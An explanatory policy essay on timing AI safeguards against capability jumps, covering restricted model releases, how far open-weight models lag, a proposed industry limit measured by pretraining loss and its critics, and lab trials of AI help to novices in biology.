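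A duty to report can also reveal progress that the public record doesn't yet show. Lehane supports requiring companies to promptly notify any organisation whose security their models breach during development or evaluation. This would cover unreleased models, but it would reveal only those that breach an organisation's security.

### How long a restricted release holds

A company whose model crosses the threshold too early can limit who can use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. This gives defenders time until someone else releases an equally capable model without restrictions. That time ends, at the latest, when an equally capable open-weight model is released, because anyone can download its parameters and nobody can then withdraw them or control their use.

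Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimates it at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

In the example, a model reaches the threshold in month 3 and the safeguards are ready in month 8. If open-weight models are six and a half months behind, the capability becomes freely available in month 9.5, so with a restricted release the safeguards are ready six weeks early instead of five months late. If open-weight models are only three months behind, the capability becomes freely available in month 6 and the safeguards are still two months late. The calculation assumes that the danger comes from outsiders,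 nobody steals the model, and no competitor offers an equally good one to everybody sooner.

The last assumption is doubtful, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in the same month that OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which is nearly as capable. However, companies that host such a model can monitor customers and block accounts, which is impossible with a downloaded model.

The delay before open models catch up has been fairly predictable. IAPS used an estimate of seven months to forecast that Chinese developers would reach the level of Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. The UK AI Security Institute has since found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, a slightly stronger model than Mythos Preview. This is encouraging for planners, who can estimate how long open models will take to match one company's jump even if they did not foresee the jump.

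IAPS points out that the partners with early access through Glasswing are mainly software and technology companies, and that the programme appears to leave out the main makers of equipment that controls power grids, water treatment plants and factories. Makers without early access get no time to prepare during the restricted period.

### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a way to avoid the race between safeguards and capability altogether. Companies would agree on a level of ability that no one may exceed until the safeguards are good enough. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested measuring that level by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining:

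loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI published figures for its own models that fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Stanciuc calls them perplexity scores, but perplexity can't be lower than 1, so they must be losses. Lower is better on both measures. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

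OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin notes, they don't say where to set that limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

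Forecasts would matter less to companies that follow a limit of this kind. In the example, a company would stop at the threshold in month 3 and continue in month 8, without anyone needing to predict the jump. Loss is also available early. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be once pretraining ends, before developers have taught it to write code or solve scientific problems.

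This is also the measure's main weakness, since it doesn't account for reinforcement learning in the later stage. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that 22-point difference equals about 19 months of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A regulator who tracked only loss would have seen almost no progress while the growth rate of Epoch AI's index nearly doubled.

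In a reply of 4 December, Kaplan argues against basing a limit on loss. Such a limit would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy for companies to game, and push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Lorica notes brings alignment problems of its own.

The one estimate of how much a limit would slow progress comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which compares open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity but different release dates. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that ratio held in the example, the 10 points would take 19 months instead of 10, with a range of 13 to 29. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies, and treats halving the rate of progress as the most that a limit could achieve,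 because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't restrict.

Loss would also be difficult to compare across companies because, as Mowshowitz points out, it depends on how a model divides text into tokens and on which text the company uses for the measurement. And no one can yet tell from a model's loss what the model is able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Without such predictions, a regulator couldn't set a loss limit a chosen distance short of a dangerous capability.

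The two companies' positions are closer than this exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. A limit on both loss and the finished model's capability score would have distinguished o3 from GPT-4o. An independent body would still need to do the measuring.

### From a test score to an effect

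A model can pass an expert baseline without making it much easier to do the harm that planners fear, but all these plans treat the score as the danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks, even though o3 had by then outscored 94% of virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments. The trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, and later models may help more, but it shows that planners can't infer the effect on a beginner from an expert-level test score.

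Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They predicted that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of such an outbreak would double.

A laboratory trial is therefore a better basis for a danger threshold than a written test, but it is slow. The results for mid-2025 models came out in February 2026, when companies had already released stronger ones. With an eight-month detection delay, the margin in the example grows from 19 points to 23. A government could use the written test to decide when to start building safeguards and the trial to decide how strict they must be.

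In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of AI's effects. If they are right, a 7-month jump in a benchmark may hardly change when a hospital or ministry starts working differently, because training, procurement and legal change take years anyway.

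That argument is persuasive for uses that depend on the cooperation of large institutions. It is much less persuasive for attacks, because slow institutions add to the danger. IAPS cites figures showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. Yet in a survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed security updates at least once a month. Many said they lacked staff or feared interrupting their operations.

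Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and the margin formula supports this claim. A water company that could install an update in a week instead of three months would cut its response time by almost three months, whether the next model is on trend or far above it.
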